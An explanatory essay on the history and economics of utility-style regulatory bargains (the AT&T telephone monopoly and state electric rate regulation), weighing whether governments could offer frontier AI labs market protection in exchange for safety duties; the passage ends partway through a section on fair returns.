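# Could frontier AI labs trade market protection for safety duties, as regulated utilities did?

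## What a utility-style bargain is

In a utility-style bargain, the state protects a firm's market or legal position, and the firm takes on enforceable public duties. American gas, electricity and telephone companies worked under such bargains for much of the twentieth century. The state kept rivals out of a company's territory, and the company had to supply everyone there at prices officials approved.

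The idea has come up again for artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2026 that he foresees intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) starts from that remark in *AI as a Public Utility* and notes how common the comparison has become. It applies most directly to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a government offered a lab the kind of deal electricity companies had, what would the lab receive, what would it owe, and could either side enforce the terms?

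### The parts of the bargain

In *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, Sidak and Spulber (1996) fully describe the traditional deal, which they call the regulatory contract. Its components are entry control, rate regulation and an obligation to serve.

Protection is whatever the state gives the firm. Utilities usually received an exclusive territory, where no other company could sell the same service. Governments have given firms in other industries liability caps, which limit what a firm must pay for harm it causes, or antitrust exemptions, which permit conduct among competitors that competition law would or might otherwise forbid. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, can also be a form of protection.

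An exclusive territory depends on entry control, a rule that a firm may not enter a market without official permission. State commissions controlled entry by awarding franchises and requiring newcomers to obtain a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". A milder form of licensing sets conditions that a firm must meet before it operates, but lets any number of firms hold a licence. *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023), written for a US Senate forum on AI, gives three reasons governments have restricted entry: to make sure that firms operate safely, to prevent wasteful competition that scares off investment, and to keep service available to everyone. Only the last two call for limiting the number of firms, because a safety licence works however many firms qualify for it.

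An ordinary American business may turn customers away, as may a monopolist in most circumstances, but a utility has a duty to serve. It must supply every customer who asks, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Courts tied this duty to market protection early on. In an 1858 case about Milwaukee's gas company, the judges reasoned that an exclusive right to sell gas in the city implied an obligation to supply it on reasonable terms. The ruling appears in IPU-MSU (2017), a collection of utility case law from Michigan State University.

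A 1917 Supreme Court case tested how far the duty extended. New York's Public Service Commission had ordered a gas company with an exclusive franchise to extend its mains to Douglaston, a growing settlement of 330 houses in Queens, about a mile and a half beyond its network. Because the existing mains were nearly full, the company would have to lay some eight miles of new pipe, and it expected a return of only 2¼ percent. The Court upheld the order, ruling that a company with a franchise could not "pick and choose" the profitable parts of its territory. Sidak and Spulber explain that a utility must therefore connect a customer who brings in less than the connection costs, as long as the business as a whole still covers its costs. Some other customer then has to pay more than it costs to serve them.

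That cross-subsidy explains why the duty and the protection went together. Suppose a company serves 900 town households at a cost of $10 a month each and 100 farms at $60 each. A uniform price of $15 covers its total monthly cost of $15,000. A newcomer with no duty to serve the farms can charge town households $12 and still make a profit. The old company is then left with the farms, which each pay $15 and cost $60 to serve. Universal service today means the goal of affordable basic service for everyone, including customers who cost more to reach. That goal is hard to finance through a cross-subsidy once anyone may enter the cheap part of the market.

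The other part of the deal is rate oversight, in which regulators approve the prices a firm charges. They usually set prices to cover the firm's costs plus an allowed profit, which limits what the monopolist can charge and gives its investors a reasonable chance of a return.

A commission can order a utility to perform its duties, but it is much less clear what the utility can do when the state withdraws its protection. Sidak and Spulber argued that a state that lets in competitors while leaving the old duties in place breaks its contract and owes investors compensation. In *The Death of the Regulatory Compact*, the law professor Jim Chen (2006) replied that the contract is a misleading metaphor and noted that no court had accepted the compensation claim. Chen grants that real contracts once existed. In the nineteenth century, cities signed franchises with gas and streetcar companies, and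 the Supreme Court held Detroit to the five-cent fare in one of them. By the eve of the First World War, state commissions or city ownership had replaced most of these franchises. Utilities can still go to court over rates so low that they amount to confiscation, and *The Public Law of Public Utilities* traces the unusual constitutional right behind such challenges. But on Chen's account, that right doesn't entitle them to protection from competitors. A lab that accepted duties in return for a regulator's protection would be in the same position, unless it also got an explicit contract.

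### Natural monopoly and the other grounds for utility law

The textbook reason for giving one firm a whole territory is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. The economist Paul Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, states the condition in terms of a cost function C, which gives the cost of producing any quantity. If total output Q is split between two firms producing q₁ and q₂, the market is a natural monopoly when

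C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

and the same holds for any split among more firms. The simplest case is a firm with a large fixed cost and a small constant cost for each unit. Say a pipe network costs $100 million and each unit of gas costs $1 to deliver. One firm supplying 50 million units spends $150 million, or $3 a unit. Two firms that each build a network and supply half the market spend $250 million between them, or $5 a unit. The second network adds nothing except its cost.

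In Joskow's other example, producing q units costs 1 + q². Average cost rises once q passes 1, but one firm can still supply the market more cheaply than two until total output reaches √2, about 1.41. At an output of 1.2, one firm spends 2.44, while two firms sharing the work equally spend 2.72 in total. At an output of 2, one firm spends 5 and two spend 4. Natural monopoly therefore depends on the size of the market as well as on the technology, and growth in demand can end it.

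Competition law does not deal with this problem well. As Joskow points out, monopoly power is not in itself illegal in the United States, and a firm that wins a market because it has the lowest costs may have done nothing a court could punish. Governments therefore turned to regulating prices and entry.

McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, writes that nobody has identified a new technology as a natural monopoly since the 1930s, although almost all software meets the textbook cost condition because it is expensive to write and cheap to copy. He thinks the definition leaves out product differentiation. When customers want different things from different suppliers, several firms can compete tolerably well despite the duplicated cost. McNish would also apply the test to a particular asset or service rather than a whole company, and regulate only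 where the monopoly has lasted and the public stake is large. Scholars disagree about whether AI models qualify as natural monopolies.

Utility law has always covered more than natural monopolies. According to Kearney and Merrill (1998), in *The Great Transformation of Regulated Industries Law*, the American model that began with the railroads in 1887 applied whether or not an industry was naturally competitive, and it covered trucking and airlines. Sitaraman's 2026 essay describes the test as one of family resemblance. The businesses covered, which at times included wharves, grain elevators and blacksmiths, tended to supply essential inputs to other activities as services, which customers cannot resell. Most also had some feature that weakened competition. One is natural monopoly, and another is network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone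 does. A firm may also have a functional monopoly over customers who would find it costly to switch, even in a market with several suppliers. And some services, such as the post, need rival or neighbouring providers to connect with each other.

These grounds do not all support the same bargain. Natural monopoly is a reason both to keep rivals out, since a second network would be wasteful, and to impose duties on the single owner, who would otherwise overcharge. An essential input or a high switching cost is a good reason to require fair prices and equal treatment, but a much weaker reason to keep rivals out.

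### Plain regulation and public ownership

Plain regulation imposes duties and offers nothing in return. A factory owner must follow workplace safety rules and gets no exclusive market for doing so. Kearney and Merrill classify environmental, workplace and product safety rules separately, as "social regulation", and note that these rules kept multiplying while the old limits on competition were being removed. This matters for AI because the duties people most want from labs are safety duties, which governments have usually imposed without giving anything in return. Anyone who proposes a bargain has to explain why the state should give something up for safety tests it could simply order. Perhaps a lab cannot afford the tests while its rivals skip them, or perhaps a legislature will not require them without the industry's consent.

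The two can be hard to tell apart. The Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010 have high fixed costs, which large firms bear more easily than small ones. Rules like these protect established firms even when they also make products or banks safer. But this protection is a side effect that the state never promised, and a firm cannot lose it by behaving badly, as it could under a bargain that made protection conditional on performance.

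Under public ownership, the state gives orders as the owner and has less need to bargain for compliance. Americans have mostly avoided public ownership of infrastructure, though Chen lists exceptions including roads, airports, the postal network and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The idea has returned as a proposal for AI. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to place half the shares of leading AI companies in a public fund. One defender of the plan values it more for democratic control than for the money.

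### Two readings of utility law

Historians and economists disagree about whom the utility bargain served. The historian William Novak views it favourably. In a 2016 post on the blog Balkinization, he argues that progressive reformers used the concept of public utility to overcome the courts' hostility to regulation in the public interest. His *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* credits their movement with turning the duty to serve and non-discrimination into general principles for making corporations accountable. On this reading, the state conceded market protection in order to secure the duties.

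The economist George Stigler argued the opposite in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He claimed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and price-fixing. Stigler expected firms to prefer entry control to cash, because newcomers will claim their share of a subsidy. He calculated that American limits on oil imports cost the public about $5 billion a year, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied refiners just as well if they had not had to share it with every new refiner. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though freight grew immensely and regulators received more than 5,000 applications for certificates each year.

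Even in Stigler's account, regulation has drawbacks for the firms it benefits. Official procedure is slow and expensive, small firms get more than their market share would bring them, and outsiders gain a say in decisions such as whether a railroad may abandon a line that loses money. Novak counts as a public achievement what Stigler treats as some of the drawbacks of a valuable privilege.

The phrase "regulatory capture", which Stigler did not use, has become associated with his theory. It means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think he overstated the case. Within a decade or so, Congress and the agencies had removed many of the entry barriers that he expected industries to defend, and new environmental rules had passed over industry's objections. His evidence was also thin. He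 found stricter truck weight limits in states where shorter rail hauls made trucks closer competitors to railroads, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. But denser population could explain both the shorter hauls and the greater worry about heavy trucks. Their most useful objection here is that he assumed private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both.

Moss and Carpenter therefore treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful than it could be but still better than none, while under strong capture the public would be better off without it. They suspect that weak capture is everywhere and strong capture is fairly rare. If that is right, a lab's enthusiasm for a bargain is poor evidence that the bargain is bad. To judge it, one would have to weigh the benefits of the duties against the harm the protection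 does to everyone else.

### Frontier labs and five questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier labs. They train large models at great expense and sell access to the public and to companies that build products with them. Sitaraman's Senate statement divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The labs work mainly in the model layer, though they also sell applications, and Google owns a large cloud business. None of them has an exclusive territory or charges prices approved by a commission. A gas company needed the city's permission to dig up the streets, so the city had something to bargain with from the start, whereas a government dealing with a lab would first have to find something the lab wanted.

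Whether a bargain worked, in AI or elsewhere, depends on the answers to five questions. The Queens gas company provides an example of those answers.

1. **What protection did the state give?** The company had an exclusive franchise for its territory.
2. **What duty did the firm owe?** It had to supply the whole territory, including places where a new main would earn very little.
3. **Who checked?** The Public Service Commission, a permanent body, had the power to order an extension.
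4. **What followed a breach?** The commission ordered the work, and the company lost its challenge in the Supreme Court.
5. **Why did the firm agree?** Presumably because the franchise paid. Even while fighting the order, the company did not claim that the extension would make its business as a whole unprofitable.

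## The Bell telephone monopoly

The Bell System, controlled by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), is the standard American example of a utility-style bargain. From the 1930s until its breakup in 1984, it ran about four-fifths of the country's telephones, under regulators who approved its prices and expected it to serve everyone. This arrangement took shape in stages between 1907 and 1934, rather than through a single law or contract. At the best-known stage, in 1913, AT&T actually promised to stop buying up its competitors.

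### Vail's case for one system

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept rivals out of the telephone business until 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered it, first in small towns and farm districts that the Bell company had ignored and later in its own cities. Ajit Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the results in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (2013). By 1907, AT&T's market share had fallen from 95 percent to 49 percent and its return on investment from 46 percent to 8 percent, while the number of telephones in the country had risen from 270,000 to about six million.

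The rival systems did not connect, so subscribers to one could not call subscribers to the other. In 1913 the Hotel Oregon in Portland had an independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas. A guest who wanted to call a Bell customer had to walk to the lobby. Many businesses paid for two telephones, though Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) shows that this was good value. A business in Indianapolis paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a competitor arrived, it paid $94 a year for both services and could reach 21,000.

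AT&T's investors did less well from competition. In 1907 the Morgan banking interests took control of the company and brought back a former president, Theodore Vail, who began to campaign for "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean that every telephone user should be able to call every other. Mueller argues that the modern meaning, affordable service in every home, was not in dispute at the time. Competition was already spreading telephones quickly, and Bell charged more than its rivals.

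Vail began his argument with network effects and added that nobody knows in advance whom they will need to call. Separate exchanges could never be true substitutes, because each had different subscribers. He also opposed connecting them, because he thought this would let small companies share the benefits of a network they had not built, and that a patchwork of systems would work badly over long distances. This left a single company, and Vail accepted that a monopoly would need public supervision of its rates and service. He told shareholders in an annual report that public regulation "has come to stay". The newspaper article *Says Both Here to Stay* treated the report as a surprise.

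This argument was weaker because AT&T could have removed most of the inconvenience itself by connecting with its competitors, but it refused. In company letters that Mueller quotes, managers were waiting for the public to tire of two systems and accept a merger, with higher rates to follow. Some state commissions ordered connection anyway. California's supreme court struck down such an order as confiscation of Bell's property, while Wisconsin's upheld one.

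It is also doubtful that costs made telephone service a natural monopoly, as Janson and Yoo (2013) point out in *The Wires Go to War*. Operators still connected calls by hand, and AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that an operator could reach only about 10,000 lines because "a girl's arm is just so long". A growing city therefore needed more exchanges, with expensive trunk lines between them. Government data for 1916 show that larger companies spent more per telephone than smaller ones. Rising average cost does not rule out a natural monopoly, as Joskow's arithmetic showed, but it removes the most common reason for expecting one. Vail's best argument was the value of a connected network, but a regulator could in principle have required companies to connect their networks without granting any of them a monopoly.

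### The Kingsbury Commitment

Under Vail, AT&T bought competing companies wherever it could. By 1913 the Justice Department had sued over its acquisitions in the Pacific Northwest, and AT&T had learned that officials would treat a planned merger in Ohio as an antitrust violation. AT&T also faced the threat of public ownership. Britain had nationalised its telephones in 1911, and on 1 December 1913 Postmaster General Albert Burleson revealed that the Post Office had been studying a takeover of the American wires.

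On 19 December Kingsbury wrote to Attorney General James McReynolds with an offer. The Morning Oregonian (1913) reported its terms the next day, and Mueller describes the connection clause in more detail. AT&T made three promises:

- It would sell its shares in Western Union, the country's dominant telegraph company, and leave that company under separate management.
- It would stop acquiring control of competing telephone companies. Where it had already bought a company but not yet joined the two networks, it would submit its plans to the Justice Department and to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated interstate telephone service.
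- It would open its long-distance lines to the independents. They had to build their own lines to the nearest Bell exchange, and their customers paid ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. The offer covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and Bell's customers could not call back.

The Kingsbury Commitment neither granted AT&T a monopoly nor required universal service, although popular summaries often describe it as an exchange of one for the other. Officials accepted AT&T's offer as a way to preserve competition. McReynolds replied that it would create "full opportunity throughout the country for competition" in communication by wire. President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, was gratified that AT&T would volunteer to adjust its business "to the conditions of competition".

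AT&T escaped further antitrust prosecution for the time being, and Wilson lost interest in public ownership. The protection was incomplete, because the government continued its Pacific lawsuit. The published terms set no penalty for a breach, so the Justice Department could only threaten another suit.

AT&T kept its promise to sell its Western Union shares, but its long-distance offer had almost no effect. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent took it up. The ten-cent fee was two or three times what state commissions usually set. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8 percent between 1912 and 1913, but by only 3 percent between 1915 and 1916.

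The ban on acquisitions had more effect. Janson and Yoo show that the number of lines Bell bought fell sharply and stayed low for about three years. They present this as a correction to the usual view that the commitment was ineffective. Mueller calls it ineffectual at preserving competition but credits it with halting Bell's acquisitions for four years, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

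The ban eventually gave way because few people outside Washington wanted it. Business users were tired of paying for two telephones, and many independents wanted to merge or sell. In Kentucky, 63 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1917 that exempted telephone companies from the state's ban on mergers. That year the Justice Department also began to let Bell and the independents trade territories, as long as Bell ended up with no more telephones than before. After a trade, each town had one company instead of two. Pai objects that this protected competitors rather than competition. He calls the episode regulatory capture, but that leaves out the voters, city councils and independents who asked for the same thing as AT&T.

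### From federal control to the 1934 Act

Burleson finally gained control of the telephones during the First World War. Congress authorised a takeover in July 1918, and the Post Office ran the telephone system from the end of that month until 31 July 1919. The terms suited AT&T. The government maintained the company's dividend of $8 a share, covered its taxes, bore the risk of losses and left its managers in charge. Burleson told competing companies to merge and appointed a committee of two, including Kingsbury, to negotiate the mergers.

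Burleson also raised telephone rates over the states' objections, and a large strike broke out in New England. By the summer of 1919, AT&T, the independents, the unions and the state regulators all wanted the wires returned to private control. The experience discredited public ownership, which had been one of the threats that led AT&T to negotiate in 1913, and AT&T never faced that threat again.

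Burleson certainly sped up the return of monopoly, and Janson and Yoo see him as a significant force behind it. But he approved only 34 consolidations, Bell's acquisitions had already begun to rise in 1917, and by Mueller's count about 1,000 places still had competing exchanges after the war.

Congress removed the last federal obstacle with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let competing telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. This amounted to an antitrust exemption, which frontier labs also sought in 2026, for a different purpose. The independents had asked for the law too. Its sponsor told Congress that one regulated system was better than two, "even though it may be at an advanced rate". According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, the commission approved 271 of 274 requests between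 1921 and 1934. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939.

State commissions kept newcomers out. In 1912 a company applied to start a cheaper service in the village of New Washington, Ohio, with the village government's support. The state commission refused the application on the principle that one well-regulated company should serve each place. Such control over entry protected the independent companies in their territories as much as it protected Bell in its own.

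The Communications Act of 1934 brought the federal duties together and created the FCC to enforce them. An interstate telephone company had to provide service on reasonable request, without unreasonable discrimination and at just and reasonable charges, which regulators judged largely by its costs. It also needed a certificate before building new lines. The Act's stated aim was to make service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", but it set no target or subsidy for household telephones and left local rates to the states. AT&T now had real protection and enforceable duties, but no contract guaranteed that the two would continue together.

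### The 1956 consent decree

AT&T bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. This made it hard for regulators to tell whether the costs AT&T passed on to customers were fair. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two companies. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, which let AT&T keep Western Electric.

In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents to almost anyone free of charge, and its later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to limit its business to regulated communications services and government work. Although its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947, AT&T could not sell computers or electronic components to the public.

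The economists Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020) studied the patent licensing in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They compared the 7,820 patents that the decree opened up with patents from other owners that were in the same technology class, were published in the same year and had the same number of citations before the 1949 lawsuit. They counted how often other companies cited each group in later patents. If citations to both groups would have changed in the same way without the decree, any gap that opened afterward measures the decree's effect.

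In the first five years, citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The economists found no effect within telecommunications, where Bell's local companies went on buying from Western Electric, so all of the increase came from other industries.

A citation is only a rough sign that one invention built on another. The difference between fields is still useful evidence, because a general fashion for citing Bell Labs should have appeared in telephone technology too. The licensing duty was also unusually easy to police, because a company could ask for a patent licence and a refusal would have been obvious. But a licence was of little use to a telephone equipment manufacturer, because the main customer already owned a supplier.

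### Who spread the telephone

On the conventional account, regulated monopoly put a telephone in almost every American home by means of cross-subsidies. Mueller sets this account out in order to reject it. Its best evidence is that 92 percent of households had a telephone just before the breakup. The Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* gives earlier figures:

| Year | Households with a telephone (percent) |
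|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0 |
| 1930 | 40.9 |
| 1940 | 36.9 |
| 1950 | 61.8 |
| 1960 | 78.3 |
| 1970 | 90.5 |

Mueller puts the share of households with a telephone in 1920 lower, at about 30 percent, but he thinks household percentages understate what competition had achieved. In 1917 AT&T counted 19,550 places with a telephone exchange, while the 1920 census listed only 15,692 incorporated places. The number of exchanges changed little afterwards. Competition had also brought telephones to the countryside. In 1920, 38.7 percent of farms had one, a higher share than among all households. In some of the regions where the independents were strongest, more than half of households had a telephone.

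Janson and Yoo give Burleson much of the credit for universal service. The Post Office charged the same for a letter wherever it went, and he applied that principle to long-distance calls by setting standard rates based on average costs. By the 1920s, state commissions were averaging local rates across whole states. City customers, who cost less to serve, were therefore helping to pay for rural ones several decades before the modern idea of universal service emerged, by Mueller's dating. This is good evidence of where the policy came from, but much weaker evidence of how many people got a telephone because of it.

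The figures don't fit any of these accounts neatly. In the first two decades after the Willis-Graham Act, the share of households with a telephone hardly changed, and the share of farms with one fell to about 25 percent by 1940, even though rate averaging was normal by then. The Depression must explain much of that. But Congress began lending money for rural telephone lines in 1949, which suggests that many farms still lacked service despite the duty to serve.

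Most of the growth came between 1940 and 1970, under the monopoly and during a long rise in incomes. The best-known subsidy, from long-distance callers to local service, began only in the 1950s and became large in the late 1960s, when most households already had a telephone. Most likely, competition built out the network and the monopoly connected most homes to it during the postwar boom. Cross-subsidies probably mattered most for the last households to join. No one knows how a competitive industry would have done over the same decades.

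### How the bargain broke down

The subsidy from long-distance calls depended on an accounting choice. The line that runs to a house costs about the same whether or not the customer makes long-distance calls. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled that regulators must divide the cost of such shared equipment between interstate and local service, but there is no single correct way to divide it. Suppose a line costs $20 a month and a tenth of its use is for interstate calls. Dividing the cost by use would charge $2 to long-distance service. If regulators charge it $5, local bills can fall by $3, and long-distance prices have to rise to make up the difference.

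From the 1950s on, regulators shifted more and more of the cost of local service to long-distance service. Local customers liked the low rates, and the transfer didn't appear on their bills. The arrangement worked only while AT&T had the long-distance market to itself. By then microwave radio could carry calls between cities without a continuous wire, so a newcomer could build a route fairly cheaply and undercut AT&T's long-distance price, which included part of the cost of local service.

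MCI, a small company, applied in 1963 to build a microwave route between Chicago and St. Louis for business customers. The FCC approved it in 1969 and soon opened the market for private business lines to other companies. In the mid-1970s MCI began to sell ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC ordered it to stop, but a federal court overruled the commission in 1977. MCI had no duty to serve remote towns and could choose the busiest routes. AT&T complained that this was "cream-skimming", or taking only the most profitable business. The complaint had some merit, though regulators and AT&T had themselves set the prices that made those routes so profitable.

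AT&T had also tried to keep other companies' equipment off its network, mainly arguing that outside devices could damage it. It even barred the Hush-A-Phone, a small cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing a call. The FCC sided with AT&T, but in 1956 a federal appeals court reversed the decision and held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

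The next case concerned the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone system. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's general ban on outside equipment. AT&T then required customers who attached their own equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company. From 1975 the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards and a registration scheme, so any manufacturer whose product met the standards could sell it. Outside equipment did pose some real risks to the network, but AT&T had an obvious interest in exaggerating them. The registration scheme dealt with the risks and took away AT&T's veto over its competitors' products.

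In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, charging that it had used its control of local networks to shut out rivals in long-distance service and equipment. AT&T replied that antitrust law did not apply to this conduct because the FCC already regulated it, but the courts did not accept that argument. AT&T also backed a 1976 bill that would have restored its long-distance monopoly, but Congress did not pass it. AT&T had organised its whole business around protection from competitors, but it had no legal right to keep that protection, as Chen's account of utility law would predict.

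The company settled in January 1982. Under the decree that Judge Harold Greene approved that August, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and they became part of seven regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The settlement also lifted the 1956 limits that had confined AT&T to regulated services, which had become a disadvantage because it now wanted to sell computers.

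### Universal service as an explicit fund

The share of households with a telephone rose slightly after the breakup, from 91.4 percent in late 1983 to about 93 percent in 1990, although many people had feared that local service would become unaffordable. The FCC shifted some of the cost of local lines from long-distance calls to a fixed monthly charge, but in 1985 it also began to fund discounts for poor households under a programme called Lifeline.

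In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress opened local service to competition and told the FCC to support universal service openly. Every company that sells interstate telecommunications must pay into a fund, and most pass the charge on to their customers as a separate item on the bill. The fund pays for service in areas that are expensive to reach, discounts for people on low incomes, connections for schools and libraries, and rural health care. Companies get no exclusive territory in return for contributing. The rate has risen as the revenue it applies to has shrunk, and in 2025 it was more than a third of companies' interstate and international telecommunications revenue.

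The advocacy group Consumers' Research challenged the fund in court. It argued that Congress had given the FCC its power to tax without setting a limit, and that the FCC had given too much of that power to the private company that runs the fund. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2025, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Act's requirement of "sufficient" funding sets an upper limit as well as a lower one, because the FCC may not raise more than its programmes need. The Court also found the private company's role lawful, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decisions.

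## Electric utilities and rate oversight

Electricity companies reached a bargain much like AT&T's, but more directly. In 1898 Samuel Insull, president of Chicago Edison, proposed that public officials set his company's prices and keep rivals out of its territory. American states took up the idea about a decade later. The pricing method they adopted ties a utility's profit to the money it has invested, which gives the utility a reason to build more than it needs.

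### Insull's offer

Insull, once Thomas Edison's private secretary, led the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, by 1898. He made his proposal at its convention on 7 June, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Sam Insull* (2018). In the main passage, which appears in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, he argued that competition "frightens the investor", so companies have to pay heavily for capital. He wanted one company in each territory, with public bodies fixing every charge at "cost plus a reasonable profit".

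The cost of capital made up a large part of the price of electricity, because a company had to build its power station and wires before it could sell anything. On a $10 million system, a fall in the interest rate from 7 to 5 percent saves $200,000 a year, and customers receive that saving if the price is based on cost.

Insull also had trouble with Chicago's aldermen, who could license a competitor whenever they liked. In 1897 they gave a fifty-year franchise to Commonwealth Electric, a company that existed mainly on paper, apparently so that Insull would have to buy it, which he did for $50,000. Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* adds that he thought statewide regulation was better than local regulation.

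New York and Wisconsin set up commissions with power over electricity in 1907, and almost every state had followed by about 1920, according to Knowledge Problem. A commission typically protected a company's territory as long as the company served the public properly, whereas city franchises had often expired after a fixed term. The company had to meet the usual duties on service and prices and also keep its accounts in a standard form.

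Investors liked the security that state regulation gave utilities. In *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (2002), Hausman and Neufeld studied the bonds of individual companies from 1910 to 1919 and found that regulation lowered borrowing costs, but only slightly.

City reformers had other reasons to support state regulation. Many wanted expert commissioners to control franchises instead of corrupt councils. Troesken, an economic historian, notes that groups lobbying for state regulation also campaigned to reform city government and for municipal ownership. Commissions offered reformers public control of prices without the expense of buying the companies.

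Economists still argue about whose interests the commissions served. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996) attributes government's role in the industry to business and political opportunism rather than market failure. *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (Jarrell, 1978) offers some support for this view. The states that regulated first had lower prices and profits than the others before regulation, and their prices rose afterwards, which would be unexpected if the purpose was to restrain monopolists.

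Giberson discusses another explanation in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*. A company cannot move its wires once they are in the ground, so a city can push prices down until they barely cover running costs. The company will keep operating, but its investors lose money and nobody will finance the next power station. A commission that guaranteed a fair return would remove this danger. It would also raise prices in the cities that had pushed them lowest, so Jarrell's result is consistent with both explanations.

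### The price formula

A commission first works out how much revenue a company needs in a year, and then sets prices to bring in that amount:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × invested capital)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation repays the original cost of equipment over its working life, and invested capital is the part not yet repaid. Suppose a company has $2 billion of operating costs, $0.4 billion of depreciation and $10 billion of invested capital, and the commission allows a 9 percent return on that capital. The company needs revenue of $2 billion + $0.4 billion + $0.9 billion = $3.3 billion. In practice the return pays both lenders and shareholders, but this example assumes that shareholders supplied all the capital, so the whole $0.9 billion is profit.

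The next table shows what happens when this company spends another billion dollars, either on new equipment that lasts 25 years or on operations.

| $ billion a year | Starting point | $1 billion more capital | $1 billion more operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Depreciation | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Profit at 9 percent | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Required revenue | 3.30 | 3.43 | 4.30 |

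The equipment adds $90 million to the first year's profit. The extra operating cost adds nothing, although customers pay for all of it.

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a utility will use more capital than the cheapest method needs if its allowed return is higher than the return investors require. Suppose investors require 7 percent, regulators allow 9 percent, and the company can prevent power cuts either by spending $100 million a year on maintenance or by buying $1 billion of new equipment. Maintenance is cheaper, because the equipment costs $110 million in its first year, $70 million for capital and $40 million for depreciation. But the company earns no profit on maintenance, while the equipment brings in $20 million more than investors require. If the company buys the equipment, customers pay $130 million that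 year instead of $100 million.

In Averch and Johnson's model, the firm chooses its equipment as if capital cost

k − λ(s − k) / (1 − λ)

where k is the true cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how tightly the limit on returns binds. With k at 7 percent, s at 9 percent and λ at one half, the firm behaves as if capital cost 5 percent. If s equals k, the distortion disappears. If s falls below k, the company would rather not invest at all.

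Taggart, in *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing*, credits Averch and Johnson with starting an extensive literature on utilities' choice between capital and labour. In early tests, Léon Courville (1974) and Craig Petersen (1975) found that American power companies used too much capital, but William Boyes (1976) found no such effect. These economists had to estimate the cheapest mix of capital and fuel from a model, so their results depended heavily on the model's assumptions.

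Better evidence came after some states stopped regulating power plants' prices. Meredith Fowlie's *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2010) compared coal plants that faced the same federal limits on nitrogen oxides. Plants still under rate regulation were more likely to choose pollution-control equipment with a high purchase price. Steve Cicala found in 2015 that coal plants paid about 12 percent less for fuel after deregulation, which suggests that regulated plants had not tried very hard to cut costs they could pass on to customers.

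The main objection, which Joskow made in 1974, is that commissions don't apply the formula continuously. They set prices after a hearing and may not change them for years, so a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. Rapid inflation in the 1970s also pushed many utilities' returns below their cost of capital, which removed the incentive to overbuild for a time. According to *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, the traditional system worked smoothly until the late 1960s because economic conditions favoured it. The Averch-Johnson effect is probably real, but its size depends on how generous the allowed return is and how often the commission revises prices.

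### What counts as a fair return

Officials' power to set private companies' prices goes back to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on what grain elevators could charge. The Court relied partly on the elevators' market power, as Jamison explains in a history of utility regulation. For decades afterwards, companies and commissions fought over how to value the property on which a company earned its return.

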